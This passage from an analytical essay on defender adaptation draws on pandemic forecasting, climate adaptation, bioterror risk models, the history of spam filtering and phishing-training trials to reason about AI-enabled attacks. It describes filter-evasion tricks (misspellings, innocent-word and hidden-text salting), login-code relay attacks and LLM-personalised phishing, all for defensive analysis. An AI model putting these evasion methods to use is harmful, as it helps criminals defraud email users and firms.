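| 60 days | Baseline | 11% lower | 8% lower |
| 120 days | 36% lower | 93% higher | 79% lower |
| 365 days | 82% lower | 36% lower | 82% lower |

Osi and Ghaffarzadegan had the right equations and perfect counts of deaths, which no real forecaster has. In the real pandemic, turning points were hard to date even in the later months. Friedman, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Predictive performance of international COVID-19 mortality forecasting models*, found that forecasts made six weeks before a peak in daily deaths missed its date by a median of 20 days.

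Modellers have no data on an AI threat that hasn't yet struck. If there have been no automated attacks, no statistical technique can estimate how strongly firms respond to them. When the attacks begin, a fixed-defender model may fit the first months of losses very well, but a model with the right response built in would fit them equally well, so the early fit can't be used to choose between the two.

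The modeller could instead observe behaviour directly, for instance by surveying how many firms call suppliers back or measuring how quickly they install urgent patches. The contact data in the table, which served the same purpose, helped a great deal at 120 days but very little at 60, when there was little behaviour to observe. A survey of today's habits is therefore a useful starting point, but it won't show how people will behave once they are frightened.

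Modellers can estimate the missing numbers from past responses to spam, phishing and faked photographs. But Osi and Ghaffarzadegan report that people in different regions respond differently to the same disease, so estimates from one place may not hold in another. The step from spam to automated hacking is much larger than the step between regions. It therefore seems wiser to take a range of values from several cases than a single value from the most similar one. The range may be enough to show whether the response matters, which depends largely on how the lag in response compares with the growth of the harm.

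### The "dumb farmer" and the fully adapted farm

Climate economists had to estimate adaptation to conditions that no farmer in a given place had yet experienced. Early studies raised the temperature in a crop model and recorded how far the yield fell. Some allowed for changes in fertiliser or irrigation, but none let farmers adjust fully. Mendelsohn, Nordhaus and Shaw (1994) called the resulting bias the "dumb-farmer scenario" in *The Impact of Global Warming on Agriculture* and argued that it overstates the damage.

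Suppose an acre of wheat earns $200 a year today. After some warming, the same acre would earn $100 with wheat or $180 with corn. The dumb-farmer estimate, which assumes the farmer keeps growing wheat, gives a loss of $100, but a farmer who switches to corn loses only $20. With more warming, the best use of the land might be grazing, and after that perhaps housing for retirees who want warm winters.

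No modeller could list every such option, so Mendelsohn and colleagues used land prices instead, an approach they called "Ricardian" after the economist David Ricardo, who traced rents to the productivity of land. In a competitive market, the price of a farm depends on what it can earn in its most profitable use. Land prices in hot counties therefore already include the benefits of whatever farmers there do about the heat. They compared farm values across almost 3,000 US counties with each county's average temperature and rainfall, adjusting for soil, nearby cities and other differences. They used the pattern to predict how warming would affect farms across the country. For 5°F of warming, their estimates ranged from a 4.9% loss in farmland rents to a 1.2% gain.

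Mendelsohn and colleagues compare counties with different climates, assuming that each county's economy has completely adapted to its own climate. This leaves out how a cool county would adapt as it warmed. In a comment with the same title, Quiggin and Horowitz (1999) objected that switching crops costs money and that the damage depends mainly on how fast the climate changes. A wheat farmer may need new harvesting equipment, irrigation and knowledge to grow corn. If the switch costs $400 an acre and earns an extra $80 an acre each year, it takes five years to pay for itself, ignoring interest. If the best crop changes again after three years, the farmer would have done better to stay with wheat.

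Quiggin and Horowitz's *Costs of adjustment to climate change* (2003) argues that the costs of climate change are mainly costs of adjustment, and that warming reduces welfare whenever it outpaces the rate at which capital would adjust anyway through the market. Replacing a tractor that lasts 15 years with a different kind costs nothing extra in year 15, but a great deal in year three. The same reasoning applies to security equipment. A bank that replaces its login system every eight years can adapt cheaply to a threat that develops over a decade, but a threat that develops in a year could force it to scrap a system it has just bought.

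It is also hard to separate the effect of climate from other differences between places with the Ricardian method. *Quantifying Economic Damages from Climate Change* (Auffhammer, 2018) describes how Schlenker, Hanemann and Fisher re-examined the 1994 results in 2005. The 1994 analysis had left out irrigation, which raises farm profits in many dry, hot places. When they used only counties east of the 100th meridian, where most farms rely on rain, the estimated effect of warming changed from slightly beneficial to clearly harmful.

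A cybersecurity modeller could be misled by a similar shortcut, using banks' losses to forecast what hospitals will lose once they have adapted to AI-enabled attacks. Banks have faced determined criminals for decades, but they also have regulators, large security budgets and the ability to reverse some payments. Their low losses might be due more to these advantages than to experience, and hospitals would still have to pay for the transition.

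### How much farmers have adapted to heat

Economists can also try to measure what farmers actually did, instead of assuming either a "dumb farmer" who never adapts or one who adapts fully. Burke and Emerick (2016), in *Adaptation to Climate Change*, compared US counties that had warmed much more than others with those that had warmed less. They took five-year averages of yields and weather, two decades apart, and tested whether yields had done worse in the counties that warmed more. Farmers there had had about 20 years to respond, so if they had adapted well, a lasting rise in heat should have done less harm than a single hot summer.

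Burke and Emerick concluded that longer-run adaptation had offset less than half of the short-run damage from extreme heat, and more likely none of it. Their median estimate, quoted in the American Economic Association's summary of the study, is that climate change will leave corn yields about 15% lower by mid-century than they would otherwise be. Losses each year would be similar to those from the American drought and heat wave of 2012.

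Auffhammer points out a weakness in this comparison. Estimates of the harm from a single hot summer may already include some adaptation, such as what farmers do within the season or have learned from earlier heat. If so, finding no difference between short-run and long-run harm would mean only that 20 more years had added little adaptation, not that farmers had failed to adapt.

A later study from China gives a similarly modest figure. *Adapting agriculture to climate change through growing season adjustments* (2021) estimates that by the end of the century, corn farmers at a typical site could avoid up to 9% of the crop damage from climate change by planting two to six days earlier and shortening the growing season by another three to six days. It found no clear evidence of a longer-run response.

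People have adapted to heat far better in their homes than in growing corn. Auffhammer describes research by Barreca and colleagues, who found that the effect of a hot day on US mortality fell massively as air conditioning spread. One likely reason for the difference is that households could buy a machine that solved most of the problem, while corn farmers had nothing comparable. If Schubert's sleepwalk bias were at work, people would forecast too little adaptation in both cases. Applying the air-conditioning record to corn would have led them to forecast too much.

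Air conditioning also shows that leaving out adaptation can make a forecast too low. San Francisco has cool summers, and few homes there have had air conditioners. If its summers come to resemble those of Fresno, a much hotter inland city, many residents will buy them. A forecast of electricity use based on today's homes would miss most of the increase. An assessment should include both the heat deaths that air conditioners prevent and the electricity they use.

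Some responses work only for a while. Auffhammer gives the example of a farmer who pumps groundwater through a dry year but would empty the aquifer by doing so every year. Security staff who work through the weekend to contain an attack can't keep up that pace for long either. A modeller who measured their performance in one emergency and assumed it would continue for years would overestimate the defence.

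### Attackers who watch the defenders

Terrorists choose their targets, unlike viruses and heat waves. In 2006 the US Department of Homeland Security assessed the risk that terrorists would release each of 28 biological agents. Its analysts drew a tree of possible events, from the decision to attack through to the casualties, and asked experts for the probability of each branch. The experts had to estimate how likely terrorists were to choose a given agent or target much as they would estimate the chance of an earthquake.

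The National Research Council reviewed the assessment in 2008 and recommended against using it for decisions until the department had corrected it. One of its main objections was that the probability of a terrorist's choice should be "an output of analysis, not an input". The department had accounted for defences but had treated attackers' choices as fixed. If the government stockpiles a vaccine against anthrax, terrorists who know this have a reason to choose something else, and probabilities that experts supplied before the purchase can't reflect this change.

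In *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment*, five members of the review committee (Parnell, Borio and colleagues, 2008) illustrated the criticism by imagining the same method applied to the attacks of 11 September 2001. Experts would have given small probabilities to the choice of the World Trade Center and to the use of planes, and multiplying these would have made the risk look insignificant. The example is not quite fair, because any sound method would give one specific plot a low probability in advance. The method's more serious fault is that its probabilities stay the same when the defences change.

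Attacker-defender models calculate which attack terrorists would choose. Analysts at the Naval Postgraduate School had adapted such models from military planning, and Brown, Carlyle and Wood proposed one for bioterrorism in *Optimizing Department of Homeland Security Defense Investments*, an appendix to the 2008 review. In their model, the government first chooses its defences, which are too large to hide. The attackers see them and choose the attack with the highest expected damage. The government then limits the damage with whatever its earlier spending has made available, such as stocks of vaccine. The model finds the initial defences that minimise the maximum expected damage, after allowing for the government's final response.

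Brown and colleagues give a small example with made-up numbers. The table shows part of it, with the expected damage from three attacks before any emergency response.

| Defence | Cost | Attack A | Attack B | Attack C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| First option | 2 | 10 | 5 | 7 |
| Second option | 3 | 6 | 8 | 7 |

With a budget of 3, the government can afford either option but not both. Suppose its experts put the chance of attack B at 60%, and of A and C at 20% each. The expected damage is then 6.4 under the first option and 7.4 under the second, so the first, which is also cheaper, looks better. But attackers who see the first option will choose attack A and do damage of 10, the same as if the government had spent nothing. If they see the second option, the most damage they can do is 8. The government can then reduce this to 6.5 by dividing its emergency response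 so that attacks B and C do equal damage.

The calculation assumes that attackers know the defences, can carry out every attack on the list and want to do as much damage as possible. *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment*, a chapter of the same review, acknowledges that this is very conservative and defends it as good management. If the terrorists want something else, the real damage will be lower than the model's figure. An overestimate is acceptable in an upper limit on total damage, but it could still lead a government to spend heavily against an attack that nobody is planning. To help compile the list of attacks, the chapter recommends exercises in which people play the terrorists. These can reveal overlooked attacks but can't by themselves show how to divide a budget between defences.

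The aim of most AI-enabled crime is profit, so a modeller would have to replace damage with expected earnings as the attackers' objective. A ransomware model could let gangs choose between encrypting a firm's files and threatening to publish them. Better backups would reduce the earnings from encryption, and some gangs would switch to threatening publication, as they have before. The benefit of the backups would then be the encryption losses they prevent minus the additional losses from stolen data. A model that treats attackers' behaviour as fixed would count only the prevented encryption losses.

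## How did email adapt to spam?

Senders of spam, or unsolicited bulk email, and the people trying to block it have been adapting to each other for about 30 years. Filters now stop nearly all spam, and Americans kept using email, which some observers in 2003 feared they might abandon. A forecast that assumed defences would stay at their 2003 level would have been far too pessimistic. It would also have been wrong to assume that spammers would not change, because they got round one defence after another and for years sent more spam each year.

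### Blocklists, keyword rules and learned filters

Automated bulk-mailing software appeared in 1994 and 1995 and let one person send an advertisement to a huge number of email addresses for almost nothing. By 1998, volunteers were publishing blocklists of the internet addresses that spam came from, so that mail servers could refuse mail from them. Spammers moved to new addresses or sent their mail through other people's badly secured servers.

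Users could also write rules, such as deleting every message that contained the word "Viagra". Spammers soon wrote "V1agra" instead (MCP Magazine, *Understanding Bayesian Analysis*, 2003). The programmer Paul Graham spent about six months writing such rules. In *A Plan for Spam* (2002), he reported that looking for the single word "click" caught 79.7% of his spam and wrongly flagged only 1.2% of his real mail. But the last few percent of spam was very hard to catch, and stricter rules produced more false positives (real messages mistaken for spam).

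The alternative was a program that learned the signs of spam from examples and could relearn them as spam changed. In *A Bayesian Approach to Filtering Junk E-Mail*, Sahami, Dumais and colleagues (1998) trained such a filter on 1,538 messages and tested it on 251 that arrived later. Using only the words in each message, the filter caught 165 of the 175 junk messages but misfiled five of the 76 real ones. They then added about 35 telltale phrases and 20 other clues, such as whether the sender had a university address and whether the message arrived at night. With these, the filter caught 172 of the junk messages and misfiled no real mail.

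The test was small, but Sahami and colleagues thought the technology was mature enough to use. According to Coding Horror's *Some Plan(s) for Spam*, most people hadn't heard of it until Graham's essay made it known in mid-2002. About four years of the response lag therefore came between researchers finding a good method and many people using it.

### How a Bayesian filter scores a message

Graham began with about 4,000 spam messages and 4,000 real ones, and counted how often each word occurred in the two collections. He then gave each word a spam probability:

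*p = (b / n_b) / (2g / n_g + b / n_b)*

Here *b* and *g* are the word's counts in spam and in real mail, and *n_b* and *n_g* are the numbers of messages in each collection. A word that occurs 200 times in the spam and five times in the real mail gets a probability of about 95%. Graham added the 2 in the formula to reduce false positives. Without it, the word would get 98%. He kept every probability between 1% and 99% so that no single word could determine whether a message was classified as spam.

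To score a new message, the filter takes the 15 words whose spam probabilities are furthest from 50% and multiplies their odds. In Graham's mail, "sex" had a spam probability of 97%, or odds of about 32 to 1, and "sexy" had 99%, or 99 to 1. A message with both words and no other evidence would have odds of about 3,200 to 1, or a 99.97% probability of being spam.

Innocent words lower the odds that a message is spam. Graham often discussed the programming language Lisp in his email, and no spammer had ever mentioned it to him. A word like that has a spam probability of 1%, or odds of 1 to 99. Adding it to the message above brings the odds down to 32 to 1, or 97%. A second such word brings them down to about 1 to 3, or 25%, and the message reaches the inbox.

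Multiplying the odds treats each word as independent evidence, although "sex" and "sexy" often occur together. The filter therefore tends to be overconfident, and few messages get a middling score. Sahami and colleagues didn't think the probabilities were very accurate, but the filter's scores still separated junk from real mail well.

The user also has to decide how sure the filter should be before it hides a message. If losing a real message is *k* times as bad as seeing a spam message, the filter should hide only messages whose spam probability exceeds *k/(k + 1)*. Graham's threshold of 90% implies that losing a real message is nine times as bad, and the 99.9% threshold used by Sahami and colleagues implies that it is 999 times as bad.

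Misspellings don't help much against this kind of filter. Once a few users have marked messages containing "V1agra" as spam, the misspelling becomes stronger evidence of spam than the correct spelling, because it hardly ever appears in real mail. Adding innocent words works better, but the spammer has to know which words are innocent for a given recipient. Partly for this reason, Graham wanted each user to have a filter trained on their own mail, but most people came to rely on filters run by their email provider or employer. Spammers can open accounts with a large provider and test their messages against its filter before sending them widely.

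### Why the spammers didn't stop

Graham expected good filters to put spammers out of business. He wrote that even without filters, at most 15 people in a million responded to a spam, so a further drop in responses would make many campaigns unprofitable. He was right about how well filters could work, but spam volumes kept growing for six more years.

Suppose each response earns the spammer $50. A million messages then bring in $750 if nobody has a filter. If everyone has a filter that misses only five spams in 1,000, as Graham's did, revenue falls to $3.75. Pew Research Center's *Spam 2007* (2007) reports that 71% of American email users said they used a filter from their provider or employer. If the other 29% had no filter, a million messages would bring in about $220, and the campaign would still be profitable if it cost less than that to send. Some of that 29% may have had filters without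 knowing it, but the example shows how an unprotected minority can keep an attack profitable for years, so that spam keeps reaching everyone else's filters too.

Spammers also found cheaper ways to send. In 2003, they began working with virus writers, whose programs took over strangers' computers and sent spam from them. The computers' owners paid for the electricity and the internet connection. Gaudin (2004) reports in *Record Broken* that an analyst at the security company MessageLabs estimated that 70% of spam came through hijacked machines. Blocking one address achieved little when a spammer controlled a network, or botnet, of thousands of machines. Blocklist operators therefore began to update their lists automatically as new addresses started sending spam.

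Other spammers put their sales pitch inside a picture, so the filter had no words to score. Filter makers then added software that could read text in images or recognise pictures it had seen before. Legislators had less success. The US CAN-SPAM Act, which set rules for commercial email, took effect in January 2004. Spam's share of worldwide email fell from 63% that month to 52.8% in March, then rose to 67.6% in April. The MessageLabs analyst guessed that major spammers had paused only to work out how to make their mail look legal.

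Shutting down the machines that controlled botnets had a larger effect, though at first a brief one. In November 2008, internet carriers cut off McColo, a Californian hosting company that many spammers used. Google's *2008* (2009), a review of the year's spam, reports that spam volume fell by 70% and then rose by 156% from that low by late January. That brought it back to about 77% of its old level.

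Worldwide spam volume peaked in late 2008 and had fallen a lot by 2013, according to *Different focus on spam needed* (2013) from Virus Bulletin, a company that tests security products. Further botnet takedowns, better filters and more lucrative kinds of crime probably contributed, but the figures don't separate these causes.

Email providers also made it harder to forge a sender's address. The owner of a domain, such as a bank, can publish a list of the servers allowed to send its mail and digitally sign each message. The recipient's provider checks both and can reject a forgery. Since 2024, Google and Yahoo have required bulk senders to authenticate their mail this way. But authentication shows only which domain a message came from, so spammers can still pass these checks by registering their own domain or breaking into a legitimate account.

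### More spam, fewer complaints

The most quoted measure of spam is its share of all email. MessageLabs put this at about half in mid-2003. Its record figure of 82% for April 2004 covered only US email. Worldwide, spam's share reached 88% in 2010, then fell to 49.7% in June 2015, according to the security company Symantec. These figures come from several firms, and Grooten (2015), in *Spam levels fall below 50% for the first time in 12 years*, warned that different methods and sources can give significantly different results. He took the decline more seriously than the exact number and thought it implied at least a fourfold drop in volume.

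Percentages of traffic also make the changes look smaller than they were. There is one spam message for every real one when spam is 50% of traffic, and more than seven when it is 88%. If the volume of real mail had stayed constant between 2010 and 2015, the fall in spam's share would have meant that spam volume fell sevenfold.

The firms counted spam before filtering, so none of this shows what people saw in their inboxes. Pew asked Americans about that in four surveys between 2003 and 2007. The table shows the percentage of email users who gave each answer.

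| Answer | 2003 | 2004 | 2005 | 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam makes email unpleasant or annoying | 71% | 77% | 67% | 63% |
| Spam has made me trust email less | 52% | 62% | 53% | 55% |
| Spam has made me use email less | 25% | 29% | 22% | 19% |
| I get more spam in my personal account than before | – | 24% | 28% | 37% |
| I have bought something advertised in a spam | 7% | 5% | 6% | 4% |

Annoyance peaked in 2004 and then fell, even though more people reported getting more spam. A model that assumed harm in proportion to volume would have predicted rising annoyance. Pew changed the wording between surveys, so small differences mean little. Before 2007 it asked whether spam made "being online" unpleasant, and the 2004 question about volume covered only the weeks since the start of that year. But the share of internet users who called spam a big problem also fell, from 25% to 18%.

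Pew attributed this partly to people having learned to deal with spam. More of them used filters, 44% had taken steps to hide their address, and the share who had ever clicked on a link in a spam email fell from 33% to 23%. The spam also became less offensive. The share of users who had received pornographic spam fell from 71% in 2004 to 52% in 2007. Some people may also have got used to spam. But trust in email did not recover. Users were about as likely in 2007 as in 2003 to say that spam had made them trust email less.

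Spam traffic and the amount of spam reaching inboxes can even move in opposite directions. Google estimated that the average user without a filter would have received 45,000 spam messages in 2008. A filter that missed five in 1,000 would have let through 225. If volume halved but the filter missed twice the share, the user would still have seen 225. iTnews' *Spam filters less effective, report says* describes a similar case during a later decline in global volume, when many products missed twice as much spam in tests as they had in recent months. Grooten, who ran the tests, suspected that spammers were getting better at avoiding blocklists, perhaps by sending from hijacked legitimate systems.

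### What the adaptation cost

The economists Justin Rao and David Reiley estimated in *The Economics of Spam* (2012) that spam cost American firms and consumers about $20 billion a year. Spammers and the merchants who advertised through them took in about $200 million worldwide, or about $1 for every $100 that spam cost other people.

The $20 billion combines two kinds of cost. The time people spend deleting spam that gets through is residual harm, while companies' spending on filters and extra servers is adaptation cost. Rao and Reiley thought the total would have been much higher without the investment in filters.

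The harm from lost messages is harder to measure. Graham noticed that false positives become more dangerous as filters improve, because people stop looking through what the filter has caught. In 2007, 46% of users told Pew that they never or almost never checked their spam folder. Filters still hide real mail, and *Here's why your emails might be going to spam* (Fisher, 2026) advises senders whose messages never arrive.

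Filtering also favours large providers. When one Gmail user marks a message as spam, Google can use the report to protect every other user, while a small provider gets far fewer reports to learn from. Rao and Reiley noted that webmail was concentrated in three firms, Microsoft, Yahoo and Google. This made adaptation quicker in one respect, because a single improvement could protect hundreds of millions of people, but it also gave them a great deal of power over whose email arrives.

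Rao and Reiley warned that many proposals for ending spam assumed that spammers would not adapt. One popular idea was to charge a small fee for each email, which would cost ordinary users almost nothing but ruin anyone sending millions. But if spammers send from hijacked computers, the computers' owners may have to pay. The fee would still limit spammers who use their own accounts, but a forecast that assumed all spammers would keep their old methods would exaggerate its effect.

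### Spam written by AI

By April 2025, language models were writing at least 51% of the spam in one large dataset. Hao, Tran and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing the Prevalence of LLM-Generated Malicious Emails*, examined messages that the security company Barracuda had caught since February 2022. They assumed that people had written all of the email from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and used it to measure how often their software mistook human writing for AI writing. The AI share was only 14% in business email compromise, where criminals write fewer and more careful messages.

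These are shares of the mail that Barracuda caught, so they don't show whether AI helps spam get past filters or increases the total. Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025) describes spammers using AI in fairly modest ways, seemingly to correct their English and try different wordings. Their AI-written messages sounded no more urgent than those written by people. AI hasn't obviously raised spam's share of email traffic. Kaspersky (2026) put it at 44.99% for 2025, a little below Symantec's figure from ten years earlier.

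Defences that depend on recognising a previously reported message are weaker when attackers can easily reword it. In 2002, Graham predicted that spammers would vary their text automatically if filters began matching copies. Help Net Security's *AI is driving a new kind of phishing at scale* (2026) reports that security teams now encounter thousands of warning signs that never recur, which makes blocklists less useful.

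Attackers have also revived the trick of adding innocent words. *Million Email Phishing Campaign Uses Text Salting* (Underhill, 2026) describes over a million phishing emails, found between April and July 2026, that contained harmless text hidden from the recipient. Such text can apparently still mislead the newer AI filters, even though they are far more complex than Graham's.

The best filters have hardly declined in laboratory tests. Virus Bulletin's *VBSpam comparative review March 2016* (2016) reports that a Bitdefender product caught 99.99% of spam and blocked no real mail. In March 2026, Virus Bulletin (2026) certified seven of the nine full products that took part publicly. In June, according to Virus Bulletin, a newer Bitdefender product caught 99.982% of spam and again blocked no real mail. It missed about two spams in 10,000, compared with one in 2016, but this isn't good evidence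 of a decline because the test messages were different. The published results may also make the industry's filters look better than they are. Răileanu and Luca's *VBSpam email security comparative review* (2026) explains that half of the products in the June test took part privately, and the results for those products remain secret.

Some people's inboxes have still become much worse. Kafasis (2026) writes in *Robots Are Ruining My Inbox* that until very recently nearly everything that reached him was valid, but that dozens of AI-written pitches now get through every day. Tanna (2026), a software engineer, describes in *Reader Mail* a similar increase in messages that praise his work and then try to sell him something. Both writers have public websites, where software can easily find an address and something to praise. There doesn't seem to be a recent survey like Pew's showing how common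 this is.

A small drop in filter quality can't explain the gap between these accounts and the laboratory results. If a filter missed two spams in 10,000, Kafasis would have to be sent more than 100,000 a day for two dozen to get through. The tests probably use a different kind of mail from the kind these accounts describe. Much of their spam comes from trap addresses, which exist only to attract it and have no owner whose work a sender could praise. A polite, individually written message from a new address may not count as spam by the usual definition, since nobody sent the same text in bulk.

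It also resembles the short, neutral notes with links that Graham thought filters would force spammers to send. He expected such notes to sell very little because they would leave no room for an exciting pitch. A language model can instead write a pitch around the recipient's interests, using words that are common in their real mail. It is unclear whether enough people buy anything for the senders to continue.

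Kafasis used to treat a long, well-written email as probably worth reading, because writing it had taken effort. Many people must have used the same rule without thinking about it, and it no longer works. Heer (2026), in *Robots Are Ruining My Inbox, Too*, regrets that email's inventors didn't charge a small amount of postage, which would again put some burden on senders. Most of these senders seem to use their own names and accounts, so postage might work better against them than against botnets, until they found a way to avoid paying.

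For now, some recipients are adapting by ignoring strangers. In *Why I am not reading your AI-generated email*, Blekhman (2026), a professor, writes that he recruited nearly all his postdoctoral researchers, and most of his graduate students and staff, through informal emails. He now gets about 20 a day, almost all AI-generated. He doesn't consider them spam, but he can't bring himself to read them. A good applicant who writes to him today may get no answer, and that loss would not appear in any measure of filter performance.

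## Did people learn to resist phishing?

In a phishing attack, a criminal poses as someone the victim trusts to get a password, money or access to a computer. People have known about the trick for 30 years, but in recent tests employees still clicked on roughly one simulated phishing email in ten. Training has made little difference to that rate. Browser warnings and better login systems have probably protected far more people than training has, because they can work even after someone has believed the email.

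Phishing began in the mid-1990s, when thieves posed as employees of America Online (AOL), then a leading US internet provider, and asked customers for their passwords. In response, AOL added a notice to its message windows saying that its staff would never ask for a password. Around 2003, criminals began imitating banks on a large scale. That year, companies and law enforcement agencies formed the Anti-Phishing Working Group to share information about attacks. In October 2006, new versions of Internet Explorer and Firefox began warning people about known phishing sites. Employers also tried to teach their staff to recognise phishing emails.

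### A trial in a hospital system

Many employers send their staff fake phishing emails. In "embedded training", anyone who clicks the link sees a web page explaining the mistake. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, by Ho, Mirian and colleagues, tested this method in a randomised trial of 19,789 employees at UC San Diego Health in 2023.

The hospital system randomly divided its employees into five groups. Each employee received one fake phishing email a month for eight months. In four of the groups, employees who clicked saw either a page of tips or an interactive exercise, and the training was either general or about the email they had just fallen for. Those who clicked in the control group saw only an error message. The order of the ten different emails varied, so the researchers could separate the effect of training from the effect of an unusually convincing email.

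Employees in the training groups clicked only 1.7 percentage points less often than the control group. The choice of email mattered much more. Only 1.8% of recipients clicked on a request to reset their Outlook password, but 30.8% clicked on a supposed change to the vacation policy. The average across all emails was about 13%. If an attacker sent a typical email to 1,000 employees, training would prevent about 17 clicks, but more than 100 employees would still click. One stolen login may be enough to get into the network.

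Repeated attempts also caught people who had seemed safe. About 10% of employees clicked in the first month, but 56% had clicked at least once by the eighth. Hundreds avoided seven emails and then fell for the last one. Embedded training can't prepare these people, because they see it only after they click.

The hospital system also required a general security course every year. Ho and colleagues found that people who had just taken it clicked no less than people who had taken it almost a year earlier. A benefit that lasted only a few months should have produced a difference. Nobody had randomised the timing of the course, and the comparison would miss a benefit that lasted all year. But earlier studies found that people's scores on security quizzes fall back to their old level within about five months, so a lasting benefit seems unlikely.

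Few people paid much attention to the embedded training either. More than half of the visits to the training pages ended within 10 seconds, and employees completed only 24% of the sessions. Those who had completed an interactive exercise were 19% less likely to click on a later phishing email than those who had seen one without finishing it. The exercise may have taught them something, but people who finish an exercise they could have closed may well already be more careful with email.

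Ho and colleagues doubt that this explains the whole difference. If finishing merely identified careful people, they argue, those who completed the pages of tips should also have done better than those who didn't, and they did not. But the two formats required different amounts of effort, which weakens this argument. Completing a page of tips took one click, while completing an exercise meant answering all of its questions. Finishing an exercise may therefore have been a better sign of conscientiousness. Even if the full 19% came from learning, and every employee could be persuaded to finish, the average click rate would fall only from about 13% to about 10%.

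### Why some studies found larger effects

In *Sustaining Cyber Awareness*, Tóth, Dubniczky and colleagues (2025) reported a much better result. They followed more than 1,300 employees of 20 related companies, mostly in Europe, throughout 2024. Anyone who fell for a fake email had to complete a short course before returning to normal work. Within six months, the share of fake emails that succeeded had halved.

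Making the course compulsory might explain the improvement, but the study can't show this because it had no untrained control group. The success rates of its emails ranged from 0% to 36%, so a change in the mix of emails could have changed the results substantially. In the hospital trial, switching from the vacation email to the Outlook one would have cut clicks by 94% even if no one had learned anything. The companies required most staff to take holidays in July and August, about six months after the first emails, and Tóth and colleagues acknowledge that this may have lowered response rates.

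An early result from a US financial technology firm also looked promising, but the effect mostly disappeared in what seems to be the full version of the same trial. *Does Phishing Training Work?* (Rozema and Davis, 2025), a poster about some 4,000 employees, reported that interactive training had increased the reporting of suspicious emails by 37%. The larger study, *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work* (Rozema and Davis, 2025), covered 12,511 employees, who each received one fake email. With interactive training, 9.9% reported it, compared with 8.9% without training. Trained employees also clicked slightly more often than untrained ones, 10.5% to 9.8%. Both differences are small enough to be chance.

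This is consistent with the small benefit in the hospital trial. Regulations required the firm to train nearly everyone, which left only 462 people in the control group. With a group that small, the margin of error on the difference in click rates is nearly three percentage points either way, so the firm's trial could easily have missed a benefit of 1.7 points. Its results do make a large benefit unlikely.

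Embedded training might even make some people more likely to click. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) examined 17 simulated campaigns sent to 19,341 university employees between 2016 and 2020. People who had clicked on one email clicked on the next one 20% of the time, compared with 9% for people who hadn't. Much of this gap reflects lasting differences between people. After adjusting for those differences, Hydari and colleagues estimated that clicking and then being shown the training page raised the chance of clicking next time by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points.

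They suggest that people may become bolder after clicking on a bad link and suffering no consequences. But everyone who clicked also saw a training page, so the estimate can't separate the effect of the page from that of the click. Pages that appealed to emotion or urged people to report suspicious emails seemed to largely eliminate the increase.

Employers have reasons to continue training even if it achieves little. In the University of Chicago's *New Study Reveals Gaps in Common Types of Cybersecurity Training*, Grant Ho points out that insurers and regulators often require an annual course, and says the requirement is probably not good value in its current form. Threat modellers should therefore not treat the share of firms that train staff as a measure of how well protected those firms are.

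Awareness may be more useful when one alert person can protect everyone else. Rozema and Davis found that employees at the financial technology firm reported nine of 17 fake emails before anybody clicked on them. A security team that acts on the first report can delete the same email from every other inbox, though it would often have to act within half an hour. This method doesn't work against an email written for a single person.

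### Warnings, codes and keys

Browser makers tried to protect people who had already clicked a phishing link. The browser checks the address of each page against a frequently updated list of known phishing sites and covers the page with a warning if it finds a match. In a 2008 laboratory study of 60 people, Serge Egelman, Lorrie Cranor and Jason Hong found that 79% of those who saw a full-page warning heeded it, while a less obtrusive warning stopped only one person. Five years later, Devdatta Akhawe and Adrienne Porter Felt analysed millions of real warnings. People ignored about a tenth of Firefox's malware and phishing warnings and about a quarter of Chrome's.

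Most people, then, will follow a clear warning at the moment of danger, but a lesson weeks earlier barely affects them. But a browser can block a phishing site only after somebody has found it, so criminals constantly set up new sites, and the first people to visit each one get no warning.

Multi-factor login requires another proof of identity besides the password, such as a code sent to the user's phone. People can still type their password into a fake site, but the thief can't log in with the password alone. Google began offering this to all its account holders in 2011, but by early 2018 fewer than 10% of active accounts used it. In 2021 Google started turning it on by default. It enrolled more than 150 million people and reported that break-ins to their accounts fell by half. Much of the response lag in this case came after a good defence was available for free, and the lag shrank when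 Google made that defence the default.

Google reported in 2019 that sending a code by text message prevented account takeovers in 96% of bulk phishing attacks but only 76% of targeted ones. A prompt on the user's phone prevented them in 99% and 90%, respectively.

Criminals can get past a login code by relaying it. The fake site passes the victim's password and code to the real site within seconds, before the code expires, and the criminal takes over the logged-in session. Criminals did this to Citibank customers as early as 2006, and software later automated the work. In July 2022, Microsoft described a campaign that had used this method to target more than 10,000 organisations since September 2021. After getting into a mailbox, the criminals looked for conversations about payments and tried to divert the money.

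A hardware key, usually a small USB device, defeats the relay by tying each login to the address of the real site. When someone registers the key with a bank, the key creates a secret for that bank's address and gives the bank a matching public code. At each login, the bank sends a new random number, the key signs it with the secret, and the bank checks the signature against the public code. The browser gives the key the address of the site requesting the login. If that site is a copy at a different address, the key has no secret for it and can't produce a valid signature, even if the user is fooled.

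Chrome began supporting hardware security keys in October 2014. Google required all its employees to use them from early 2017, and said in July 2018 that none of its more than 85,000 staff had since lost a work account to phishing. This wasn't a controlled trial, and Google's employees may be unusually hard to fool. Better evidence comes from Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company that criminals attacked in summer 2022. Three of its employees typed their passwords into a fake login page, but the criminals couldn't log in without the keys. According to Rozema and Davis, similar attacks by the same group compromised 9,931 accounts at more than 130 organisations.

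Since 2022, Apple, Google and Microsoft have built the same mechanism into phones and computers as "passkeys", so people no longer need to buy a separate device. Password managers also offer some of this protection, because they fill in a password only at the correct address. The table shows which attacks each defence can stop.

| Defence | Fake site that collects passwords | Relayed login | Email requesting a payment |
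|---|---|---|---|
| Browser warning | Yes, if the site is on the list | Yes, if the site is on the list | No |
| Code sent to a phone | Usually | No | No |
| Hardware key or passkey | Yes | Yes | No |

The last column shows why better logins haven't ended phishing. A clerk who is tricked into believing that a supplier has changed banks logs in to the firm's real account with her own key and sends the money herself. Preventing the payment takes a call-back to the supplier or a check by the bank, and firms have to adopt these separately.

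### Phishing emails written by AI

Tailoring phishing emails to thousands of individual recipients used to take too much work. *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, USENIX Security conference, August 2026) tested whether AI had removed this limit, in an experiment with 7,741 staff at a German university. Given only an email address, the researchers' software searched the web for information about the person, wrote a short profile and used it to compose an email.

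The researchers compared these messages with two generic emails, one written by a person and one by AI. A security researcher also wrote 100 personalised emails by hand, spending seven minutes on each.

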